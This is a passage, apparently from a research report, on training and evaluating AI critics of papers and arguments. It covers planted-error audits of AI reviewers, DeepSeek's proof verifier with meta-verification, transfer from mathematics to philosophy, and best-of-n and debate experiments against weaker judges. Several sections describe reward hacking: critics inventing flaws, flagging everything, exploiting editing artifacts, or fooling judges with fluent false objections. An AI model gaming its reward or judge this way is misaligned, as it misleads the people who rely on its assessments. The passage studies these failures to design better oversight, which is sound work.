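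For nine of the systems, the table gives the percentage of errors that each found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it. The last column gives the percentage of each system's objections to clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 | 1.0 / 5.9 |
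| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 | 8.7 / 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 | 7.0 / 3.5 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 | 7.4 / 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 | 3.4 / 13.0 |
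| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 | 5.6 / 22.7 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 | 3.5 / 6.8 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the researchers ran only on astrophysics, found 41% of the errors. The other two public reviewers, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, are small open models specialised for reviewing. They found between 1.1% and 2.8% of the errors, even in machine learning, and had the highest rates of false objections. OpenReviewer-8B had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, so imitating reviewers evidently did not teach it to check a paper. Its small size may also help explain why it found so few errors.

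Giving a reviewer tools helped only when it used them. Claude Code wrote no multi-line scripts with the short prompt, but it wrote 21 across the astrophysics papers with the detailed one. It could have fetched cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which had to fetch them, found many more citation errors than Claude Code in astrophysics. It did not in machine learning, probably because the models already knew much of that literature.

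Detection rates mostly rose with severity, except for general issues. In machine learning papers, the stronger systems caught on average 71% of subtle general issues, 45% of clear ones and 81% of blatant ones. The subtle errors included typos, which are easy to spot. The clear ones included evidence mentioned nowhere else in the paper and conflicts between methods and results, which are closer to faults in an argument than typos are.

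With 15 papers per field, small differences between systems mean little. Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics also nearly disappears when GPT-5.5 is given a third prompt that names the four kinds of error to look for. That prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 61% to 69%, but it also raised the share of false objections from 8.7% to 17.1%. Training on a fixed set of planted errors could have a similar effect, since it also teaches a critic what to look for.

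### How clean is a clean copy?

The false-positive rates, which are below 10% for most systems, cover only the objections to clean copies that were clearly false, so they are not the n in the formula. Skepthical made 106 objections to the clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. The adjudicators judged three of them clearly false and the rest either confirmed or ambiguous. A reward that penalised every objection to a clean copy would have penalised all 106, including the confirmed ones.

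The alternative is to have someone judge each objection, which brings back the problem that planting flaws was meant to avoid. Zubeldia and colleagues had three language models do most of this judging. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.90 when they checked whether a review mentioned a planted error, but between 0.32 and 0.58 when they judged general objections to clean copies. One of the researchers checked the verdicts on planted errors for one paper and agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases, but no person checked the verdicts on false objections.

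Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the frontier systems, the adjudication found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. But Skepthical's own mathematics module checked these objections, and in Skepthical's astrophysics reviews it identified only 7 of the 31 planted mathematical errors that the whole review caught. The module may be better at checking objections than at finding errors, but if it also fails to confirm real errors, the 67% is too high.

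A narrower penalty would avoid judging the other objections at all. Let h′ be 1 if the critic also reports the planted flaw in the clean copy, where it is absent, and use

R = h − λh′.

The critic that always raises memorisation still earns 0 with λ = 1, and the critic that questions whether the evaluations measure honesty now earns 0 instead of −1. But no other false objection lowers the reward. A developer can therefore punish some correct objections, leave many false ones unpunished, or rely on meta-verification, a second check of each reported flaw.

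Either formula also needs repeated samples, because reviews vary a great deal even when a paper's substance stays the same. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, compared automatic reviews of papers before and after harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the distinct assertions in the two reviews appeared in both. A single pair of reviews may differ for reasons unrelated to the planted flaw.

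### Flaws in a paper's reasoning

Many errors in the audit were slips that a careful proofreader might catch. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead planted errors meant to defeat a paper's main claims. A language model extracted the claims from a machine learning paper, then changed one or more passages to undermine one claim. A fresh copy of the model looked for the error, and the researchers discarded the error if the copy found it. Of 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote, only 632 survived this and the other filters. The final set, which also includes errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, contains 713 altered papers.

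The reviewing model could return up to ten excerpts it thought were wrong, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, with at least one excerpt pointing to the planted error in 39.1% of papers and at least one of its top three doing so in 19.2%. These figures aren't comparable with the audit's, because the researchers removed easy errors. They also don't include a penalty for the other excerpts, so using this score as a reward would teach a critic to use all ten guesses every time. The limits on the number and length of excerpts only stop it from marking the entire paper.

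Dycke and Gurevych measured whether ordinary reviews became more critical when a paper's reasoning no longer held, without asking the reviewers to look for errors. Their 391 damaging edits broke the link between results, conclusions and findings. For example, one edit changed a paper's claim to beat text-only baselines into a claim to beat all existing models. They compared how these edits and 540 harmless ones affected the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score.

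None of the twelve reviewing systems reacted significantly more to the damaging edits on any of the three measures. To check that the test could detect a reaction, the researchers added a comment about the flaw to existing reviews and lowered the reviews' scores. The test detected this change on all three measures.

The systems used older models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and the result no longer holds in its strongest form. In the 2026 audit, GPT-5.5 found over 60% of the planted errors when asked only for a referee report. However, the audit tested whether a review mentioned the error, while Dycke and Gurevych tested whether the review became more negative overall, so a review could pass the first test and fail the second.

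### Planted and real mistakes

A critic that scores well on planted flaws may not do as well on real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers from AI conferences. A language model made a graph of each paper's claims, evidence and methods, and the researchers graded each contradiction by its distance from a main claim. Their reviewing system, which reads a paper three times before writing a review, caught over 70% of the contradictions in main claims when it wrote four reviews per paper. It generally caught a smaller share of the contradictions farther from a main claim.

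They also tested it on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. Its reviews raised a concern similar to the authors' explanation 26% of the time and matched the explanation exactly 16% of the time. The three other systems did worse.

Several differences could explain the gap. Most of the withdrawn papers come from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were built for machine learning. Some authors' explanations were also too vague to match against a review. The mistakes had escaped the people who wrote the papers, so they may be harder to find than average. In the CriticGPT study, by contrast, the planted bugs were harder to find, because a person had already caught the natural bugs in the test. Whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than real ones therefore depends partly on how researchers collected the real ones.

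Planted flaws can also read oddly. When people examined 50 of the contradictions, they rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences and 8% as obviously written by AI. A critic in training could earn reward by spotting such passages without working out what is wrong with them. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the task was hard for small models. It would be safer to have the model that plants the flaw also make harmless edits to the clean copy, so that signs of editing don't reveal which copy is flawed.

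Even then, the planted error leaves an inconsistency in the content. When an abstract gives the number of galaxies as 140 and the rest of the paper gives it as 14, a critic can catch the error by comparing passages, without knowing anything about galaxies. Training on such errors would teach a critic to check consistency, which is useful, but a consistent research plan can still rest on a false assumption.

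### When the whole paper is unsound

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on papers that were fabricated throughout. GPT-5 invented the results and used tactics such as exaggerated gains, carefully chosen comparisons and a show of statistical rigour. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers. The researchers set the acceptance threshold so that the models would accept real submissions at about the conference's rate of 32%. At that threshold, the models accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the tactic, and at a slightly lower threshold they accepted up to 82%.

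The reviewers sometimes flagged concerns about a paper's integrity and still recommended acceptance. o3 gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of the cases where it flagged such a concern. The other two models flagged them much less often, but o4-mini still gave accepting scores in at least half of the cases where it flagged one.

The researchers then gave the models a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers and told them to check for fabrication as part of the review. At least one model raised a concern about 86% of the papers, up from 57%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional accepted papers may have been real, but a reward for raising concerns could still produce more warnings without stricter verdicts.

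Some of these warnings would earn little reward under the formula for planted flaws. When asked only to detect fabrication, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. With one flag counted per paper and λ = 1, its average reward would be 0.14. When it checked for fabrication while writing a review, it flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, for an average reward of 0.37. These models are old, but a critic that flags almost everything would still score well in any test without clean copies.

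### Planting a flaw in a philosophical argument

One possible example is LMCA's is–ought argument about Aunt Dahlia. Experts rejected the objection that its first premise already contains an "ought", because the premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

If the first premise instead said that Aunt Dahlia *rightly* believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, accepting it would mean accepting that he ought to, so the rejected objection would become correct. The two copies differ by one word, and a critic that objects whenever it sees an "ought" would gain nothing on average with λ = 1. Such pairs would target the kind of fluent mistake that fooled the judge model.

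But the original argument is not sound either. Experts rated very highly the objection that its second premise, which calls all her beliefs true, already commits the author to her moral views. The broader reward would penalise a critic for raising this objection to the clean copy. Researchers could exempt objections that experts have already accepted, but the reward would still penalise a critic for a good objection that nobody had thought of before. For most philosophical positions, a clean copy would have to be an argument to which nobody has a good objection.

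Experts would probably agree more about some types of planted flaw than others. If an argument relies on the premise that all conscious beings have moral status, and an editor makes it conclude that everything with moral status is conscious, the conclusion doesn't follow logically. Dropped qualifications are less clear. Suppose Alice limits her defence of utilitarianism to finite cases and an editor deletes the limit. Some readers would call the new version false, while others would assume that she still means finite cases. Experts are probably even less likely to agree that a planted premise such as "moral intuitions are never evidence" is a flaw, because some philosophers believe it.

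Annotators agreed about planted errors in one study of research papers but often disagreed in another. In a sample of 29 papers from *FLAWS*, pairs of annotators agreed every time on whether the planted error was a real scientific error. In the study by Dycke and Gurevych, three annotators judged whether edits damaged a paper's soundness, and their agreement score was only 0.20. If they answered yes or no, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. They disagreed most about altered conclusions and findings, for instance over whether adding "significant" made a claim false. Altered conclusions seem closer to philosophy than altered results do, so agreement on philosophy might well be poor too.

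A direct test would be fairly cheap. Experts could read both copies of an argument without knowing which is the original, then say which is worse and mark where it goes wrong. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, having five experts spend ten minutes each would cost about $83 per pair. Researchers could keep the pairs on which the experts independently marked the same fault. These pairs would be reliable training examples for a critic, but mostly of faults that experts find easily. This filter would be least likely to keep the flaws for which people most need a critic, such as an unsupported assumption that a whole field shares.

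## Transfer from mathematics and code to arguments

Reliable labels are scarce in philosophy but plentiful in mathematics and code, so a developer could train a critic on mathematics and code and then use it on arguments. The critic might learn habits that also help with arguments, such as rereading the text before claiming that something is missing, trying each step on a simple case, and staying silent when it finds no fault. The critic who wrongly raised memorisation against the honesty proposal would have avoided that mistake by rereading the proposal. But these habits would not be enough for a critic to judge whether existing evaluations measure honesty.

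A direct test would train one copy of a model to criticise proofs or code and another copy, for equally long, on something else. Experts would then rate both copies' critiques of arguments without knowing which copy wrote them. These results would support the hope:

- a larger share of the trained critic's objections are correct;
- it raises fewer objections that the text already answers;
- the improvement grows with the amount of checkable training.

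These would count against it:

- the critic improves on new mathematics and code but not on arguments;
- it writes more objections, or more confident ones, without a larger share being correct;
- the other copy improves just as much.

### A proof critic that could invent flaws

Proofs written in ordinary prose lie somewhere between code and philosophy. A reader has to judge whether each step follows, but mathematicians mostly agree on the answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for such proofs at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They call it a verifier, although it is a language model and can be wrong. They trained it in four steps:

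1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.
2. The critic learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score s. With s′ for its prediction, its reward was R_format × R_score, where R_format checks the layout and R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.
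3. This reward ignores the listed flaws, so a critic could earn full marks by scoring a bad proof correctly and inventing the reasons. Experts therefore rated a set of the critic's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings.
4. The critic trained again with the meta-verifier's rating as a third factor:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The meta-verifier is instructed to give a rating of 0 if all the reported flaws are spurious, and 0.5 if only some are spurious or if all are real but don't justify the score. The table shows the reward each of five critics would receive on a fatally flawed proof (s = 0), assuming a correct layout and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes.

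| What the critic does | Reward in step 2 | Reward in step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fatal error, predicts 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the fatal error and an invented one, predicts 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only a real but minor slip, predicts 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error, predicts 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports nothing, predicts 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last critic would get a perfect rating from the meta-verifier, which has to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, however bad the proof. The critic earns nothing only because its predicted score is wrong. If the proof were sound, the same analysis would earn the full reward. The formula therefore needs both R_score, which penalizes missed flaws, and R_meta, which penalizes invented ones.

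After this training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise could be judge hacking.

The proofs that the system later wrote are better evidence. Shao and colleagues used the critic to reward a model that writes proofs, then let that model revise its proofs using its own criticisms. Human experts graded the best results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Training with a critic that mostly invented flaws would probably not have led to these scores, but the scores don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

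Meta-verification also let the researchers label new proofs automatically. The critic analyses a proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported flaw, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to an expert or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. It relies on the observation that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

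### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reject a bad proof without finding what is wrong with it. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems, marking the first fatal error and any minor ones. A meta-verifier then compared each model's analysis with the expert's notes, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Its task was easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which had to decide for itself whether a flaw was real.

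GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but this fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the expert's. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with inadequate reasons, and a reward based only on verdicts would still have counted these as correct.

Kong and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter critic with GRPO, adding one change at a time. They tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen and scored only its verdicts. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

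| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More annotated hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| About 1,200 repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accept only if eight readings all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

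Rewarding the critic's reasons also improved its verdicts, as one would expect if it had learned to look for real errors. But the gain was 4.8 points on fewer than 94 invalid proofs, which is fewer than five proofs. Adding repaired proofs to the training data made a much larger difference. Most of the hard proofs that experts had annotated were wrong, so training on more of them had made the critic reject too much. The researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and the critic learned from these that a difficult proof can be right. A critic of arguments would need similar examples of sound arguments, since most of the critiques and reviews it could learn from find fault.

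In *AdvancedMathBench*, skill at writing proofs didn't fully carry over to criticising them. Across eleven models and 31 doctoral-level problems, the rank correlation between success at proving and balanced F1 at criticising was only 0.21. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). On the full set, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as a real error. These results give us less reason to expect that training a model to solve problems will make it a good critic of philosophy. Training it to criticise proofs seems more promising.

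### What a meta-verifier for arguments would learn from

Applying DeepSeek's method to arguments would require two kinds of expert label, one of which rates whether the flaws reported in a critique exist. LMCA's ratings for correctness and strength come close to this, and the judge model trained on LMCA already resembles a meta-verifier.

The other is a score for the position text itself, which is much harder to get. Asking experts to score a defence of utilitarianism as 0, 0.5 or 1 is close to asking whether utilitarianism is true, the question LMCA was designed to avoid. Without that score, R_score disappears from the formula, and a critic can earn the full reward by never reporting a flaw.

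A developer could instead reward the critic for each confirmed flaw and penalize it for each rejected one. But this is the break-even model again, with the meta-verifier as the judge, so whether it works depends on how often the meta-verifier accepts false objections. Planted flaws would also give the critic an incentive to report flaws, at least of the kinds that people know how to plant.

Applied to arguments, the approach in *AdvancedMathBench* would have experts list the flaws in each position text, so that the meta-verifier only had to compare each critique with the list. The list would be a rubric for one text, and like other rubrics it would miss good objections that nobody had listed. This is a smaller problem in mathematics, because an expert who works through a whole proof will usually notice a fatal error. But philosophers sometimes find a strong objection to an argument years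 after its publication.

Automatic labelling would be even riskier. The procedure labels a flawed proof correct if every copy of the critic misses the flaw, but more attempts make this less likely. More attempts help much less when an argument depends on an assumption that all the copies share. The procedure would then label the argument sound, and the next critic would learn not to question that assumption.

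### Thinking longer about arguments

Many current models can "think", which means writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If training on mathematics and code teaches general habits of checking, thinking should make these models better judges of arguments. Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the first version of LMCA, using ten pairs of models. The table gives the weighted pairwise ranking error, where lower is better and random ratings score 0.173.

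| Models | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct and Thinking | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
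| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. The average error fell only from 0.125 to 0.123. Every gap was smaller than the individual models' margins of error, which ranged from 0.016 to 0.024. Those margins overstate the uncertainty about the gaps, though, because both models in a pair rated the same critiques. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

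The comparison is a weak test of that guess. In each of the first six pairs, the same model ran with thinking on and off, and the average error across these pairs was identical in both modes. If training on mathematics had improved a model's judgement, it could have done so in both modes. Only the last four pairs compare separately trained models. The thinking models' average error was 0.003 lower in those pairs, but the models may also differ in other ways.

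In the 2025 experiment, the models wrote out some analysis even with thinking off, so the comparison was between more reasoning and less. The LMCA team's later experiment, which used single-number ratings, compared reasoning with almost none. This difference may explain why reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 4.8 in the later experiment.

Better habits might not fix mistakes like the one Opus 4 made when it gave 0.9 to the is–ought critique that experts rejected. Its analysis correctly noted that the premise describes a belief and is "grammatically descriptive", but then decided that the premise makes a hidden moral claim anyway. Opus 4 had read the premise properly but was wrong about what counts as a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues see this as a typical case of a model reaching a conclusion without much thought. They found that showing models a few rated examples made them reason more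 thoroughly and avoid some of these failures, though not all.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Newer models are much better at such questions. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues published in August 2026, combines three tests:

- LMCA (60% of the score) measures how well a model's ratings of critiques match the experts'.
- ACCoRD (20%) measures whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than another copy of it gives A alone. The researchers generated nearly 14,000 such constraints and use the 567 that they checked themselves.
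- DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about agents whose choices someone can predict or who face copies of themselves. Epoch AI notes that guessing would get 40% of them right.

On 10 August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1 on LMCA. The estimated ceiling is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of slowing, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA to start saturating in about a year.

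Only LMCA tests how well a model judges critiques. DTBench has an answer key, and Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of its questions correctly. A program can check the constraints in ACCoRD, but a model can satisfy many of them with poor answers. For instance, a model that gives every claim a probability of 50% never rates "A and B" as more likely than A. Developers could use a verifier to train a model on both kinds of task, so gains on DTBench and ACCoRD are weak evidence that a model has become a better critic.

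The timing of the rise makes transfer look plausible. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, shortly before the rise began. Epoch AI reports that since then the best score on its index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

But we can't tell from the trend which training caused the gains, because developers change many things between releases. They use different pretraining data, larger models and new kinds of human feedback, and they may add philosophy written or rated by experts. The trend would be consistent with training on mathematics causing all of the improvement or none of it. The testers also run every model at its highest effort setting, so newer models may score better partly because they reason for longer.

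Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each scored highest among their company's models on many other benchmarks but not on this index, which is weak evidence that the index measures something besides general ability. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to score the same model before and after a single kind of training.

### Experiments that change the training

Several experiments train critics in one domain and test them in another, but the test questions also have known answers. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic trained on mathematics. When a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model revised its answers using this critic's comments, it solved 54.1% of problems on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 52.4% using comments from an untrained critic. On the science test GPQA, the figures were 59.3% and 57.7%.

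Xi and colleagues tested their two-stage critic, also trained on mathematics, on TheoremQA, which includes questions from physics, engineering and finance. Its comments raised a reasoning model's accuracy by 8.75 points, to 30.38%, but its verdicts were right only 51.13% of the time, compared with 93.00% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. TheoremQA is harder, which may explain part of the drop, but the critic's helpfulness seems to have transferred better than its ability to judge whether answers are correct.

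Training a model to criticize can also improve its own answers on other kinds of tasks. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed ordinary coding practice with tasks in which the model judged whether a solution was correct. On logic puzzles, the trained model scored 6.1 points higher than the original model and 4.0 points higher than a model trained only on coding practice.

*CritICL* (2026), which adds critiques of typical mistakes to a model's prompt without any training, gives some idea of which lessons transfer between subjects. On mathematics problems, the average score was 59.7 with critiques of mathematical mistakes and 58.4 with critiques of mistakes on GPQA, a set of science questions. Wrong assumptions, missed constraints and skipped steps seem to be common to both subjects, while misused formulas and confused scientific concepts are more specific to one. The shared mistakes also occur in philosophical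 arguments, which gives some reason to hope that the lessons transfer there too.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to open-ended work, although its models were trained to answer questions rather than criticise. Each model started as a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without conversational training, and was trained on 5,000 prompts. Only the prompts and the source of the reward varied. The reward came from either a verifier that checked the final answer or a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses over a reference model's on open-ended requests.

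| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics with verifier, then conversation with reward model | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |

Training on mathematics with a verifier did transfer to conversation, producing 45% of the gain that conversational training produced on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Part of this gain may come from basic skills, such as learning to give a complete answer. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since a model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, from many fields, reached only 30.3% and 65.0%.

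These results can't show whether the answers became more correct or just more pleasing. The reward model learned from human preferences, and the judge model also scores by preference, so conversational training had an advantage on these tests. The advantage persisted when Arena-Hard's scoring discounted length and formatting, and when a second model judged the answers, but a fluent false objection could still win such comparisons.

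Conversational training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics, although the reward model never saw a reference answer. This suggests that both kinds of training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. The LMCA team reached a similar conclusion when a few hundred ratings greatly improved their judge. If this is right, training on mathematics may be one of several ways to draw out a model's ability to judge arguments, and perhaps not the best one.

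Results for judge models are mixed. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models with versions trained on 800,000 long reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1. This training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the correct answer from 65.7% to 71.1%, but its accuracy at predicting human preferences only from 65.9% to 66.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains were more even, at 3.7 and 3.0 points. The preference test may leave little room for improvement, because the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored only 68.0%.

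Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges directly on open-ended requests rather than relying on transfer alone. For each of 17,000 requests, a model slightly altered the request and answered the altered version. The judge then had to prefer an answer to the original request over the answer to the altered one. Since the researchers knew which answer belonged to which request, they could reward the judge as if the task had an answer key.

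The same method could work for critiques. A model could write the memorisation objection to the copy of the honesty proposal that lacks the restriction to newer evaluations. The objection is wrong about the original proposal, which includes that restriction, and the developer knows this without asking an expert. A judge trained on many such cases would have to compare each objection with the text. This would use arguments, rather than mathematics or code, to teach at least one of the habits that transfer is supposed to provide.

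Researchers could also test transfer directly by repeating Yin and colleagues' experiment with a larger model and scoring every version of it on LMCA. A larger model is necessary because Qwen3-4B's error on LMCA is not far below that of random ratings. The expert ratings already exist, so the test would need no new human work. It would show whether training on mathematics helps a model judge critiques, but experts would have to rate new critiques to show whether it also helps the model write them.

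## Experiments on optimising against a judge

A critic in training doesn't show the judge a fair sample of its critiques. Training favours whatever the judge scores highest, so a judge's rare mistakes can matter more than its usual accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a critic's critiques are correct and get a score of 0.9. Another 68% are wrong and score lower, and the last 2% are wrong in a way that earns 0.95. The judge misjudges only one critique in fifty. If the critic writes n critiques and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a correct one is

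0.98ⁿ − 0.68ⁿ,

which is the chance of no misleading critiques minus the chance that all n are of the ordinary wrong kind. This is 30% for one critique and 80% for eight, but it falls to 67% for twenty and 13% for a hundred. The average score of the chosen critique rises throughout.

Best-of-n sampling can reveal a weak judge before any training. Researchers sample many outputs once, then calculate how the judge's score and the real quality of the judge's top pick among n outputs change as n grows. If the score rises while quality falls, training against the same judge will probably lower quality too. The test needs some measure of real quality, so it is easiest to run on tasks with an answer key.

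### A debate experiment without training

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies how to supervise capable models, applied this method to debate in 2026. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer then writes a rebuttal. The judge, a weaker model, answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution is correct. The proposer's win rate is the probability the judge gives to "yes".

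The 28 main questions came from three checkable domains: LiveCodeBench programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and theorems to prove in the proof language Lean. The researchers chose questions that the main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got right in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts. For each question, they generated a tree of 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Generating each tree cost about $500, and judging all of it with Qwen3.6-35B cost about $3.

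The tree makes it possible to optimise each player separately. If a solution has rank r among N, where the highest rank is best, best-of-n picks it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. The critic's critiques are chosen the same way, except that the choice favours those that lower the judge's score. The main outcome is how often the proposer's chosen solution is correct, since a judge can be wrong fairly often and still move a proposer towards correct solutions.

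With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy on the ARC puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench it raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and on the Lean proofs it lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. A rebuttal round improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC. On Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate, as one would expect if the judge believed confident defences of bad proofs.

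Debate also adds text, so Arcadia Alignment let a proposer without a critic think for up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

Optimising the critic, rather than just having one, did not measurably change accuracy in any domain. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive because heavier selection relies on fewer samples, which makes the estimates noisier, and because a stronger critic may only matter once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a lot, but using the extra critiques to find the harshest one added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

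The researchers list several other limits. Best-of-n can't show whether a model would learn a trick that works on every question, as it might in reinforcement learning. The judges gave one-word verdicts, although letting one of them reason first changed little on LiveCodeBench. The debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often raised a flaw, concluded that it wasn't one and moved on. This made the judge less likely to accept any real flaw they found later. The researchers haven't yet tested domains where answers are hard to verify.

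The study is also limited as a guide to training critics, because it measures the proposer's solutions, not whether the critic's objections are true. The instructions forbade the critic to concede, so it had to invent faults in correct solutions. Even its successful critiques could rest on errors. In one LiveCodeBench problem, a token moves at random on a tree with N arms of length M, and the program must compute the expected number of moves to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, calculated 6 moves and admitted that the formula also gives 6. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

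The right answer is 5. The token reaches one end in one move, and then needs four more on average, because each attempt to reach the other end takes two moves and works half the time. The formula is wrong, but both critiques also got the arithmetic wrong, and the winning critique's error happened to count against the formula. Hidden tests would confirm its verdict on the program, but for a philosophical argument we would have no way to tell a lucky objection from a sound one.

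### RLAC: paying only for confirmed faults

Checking each objection is one way to avoid rewarding such errors. *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, does this with an outside validator. A generator writes a text, and the critic names one probable fault in it. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

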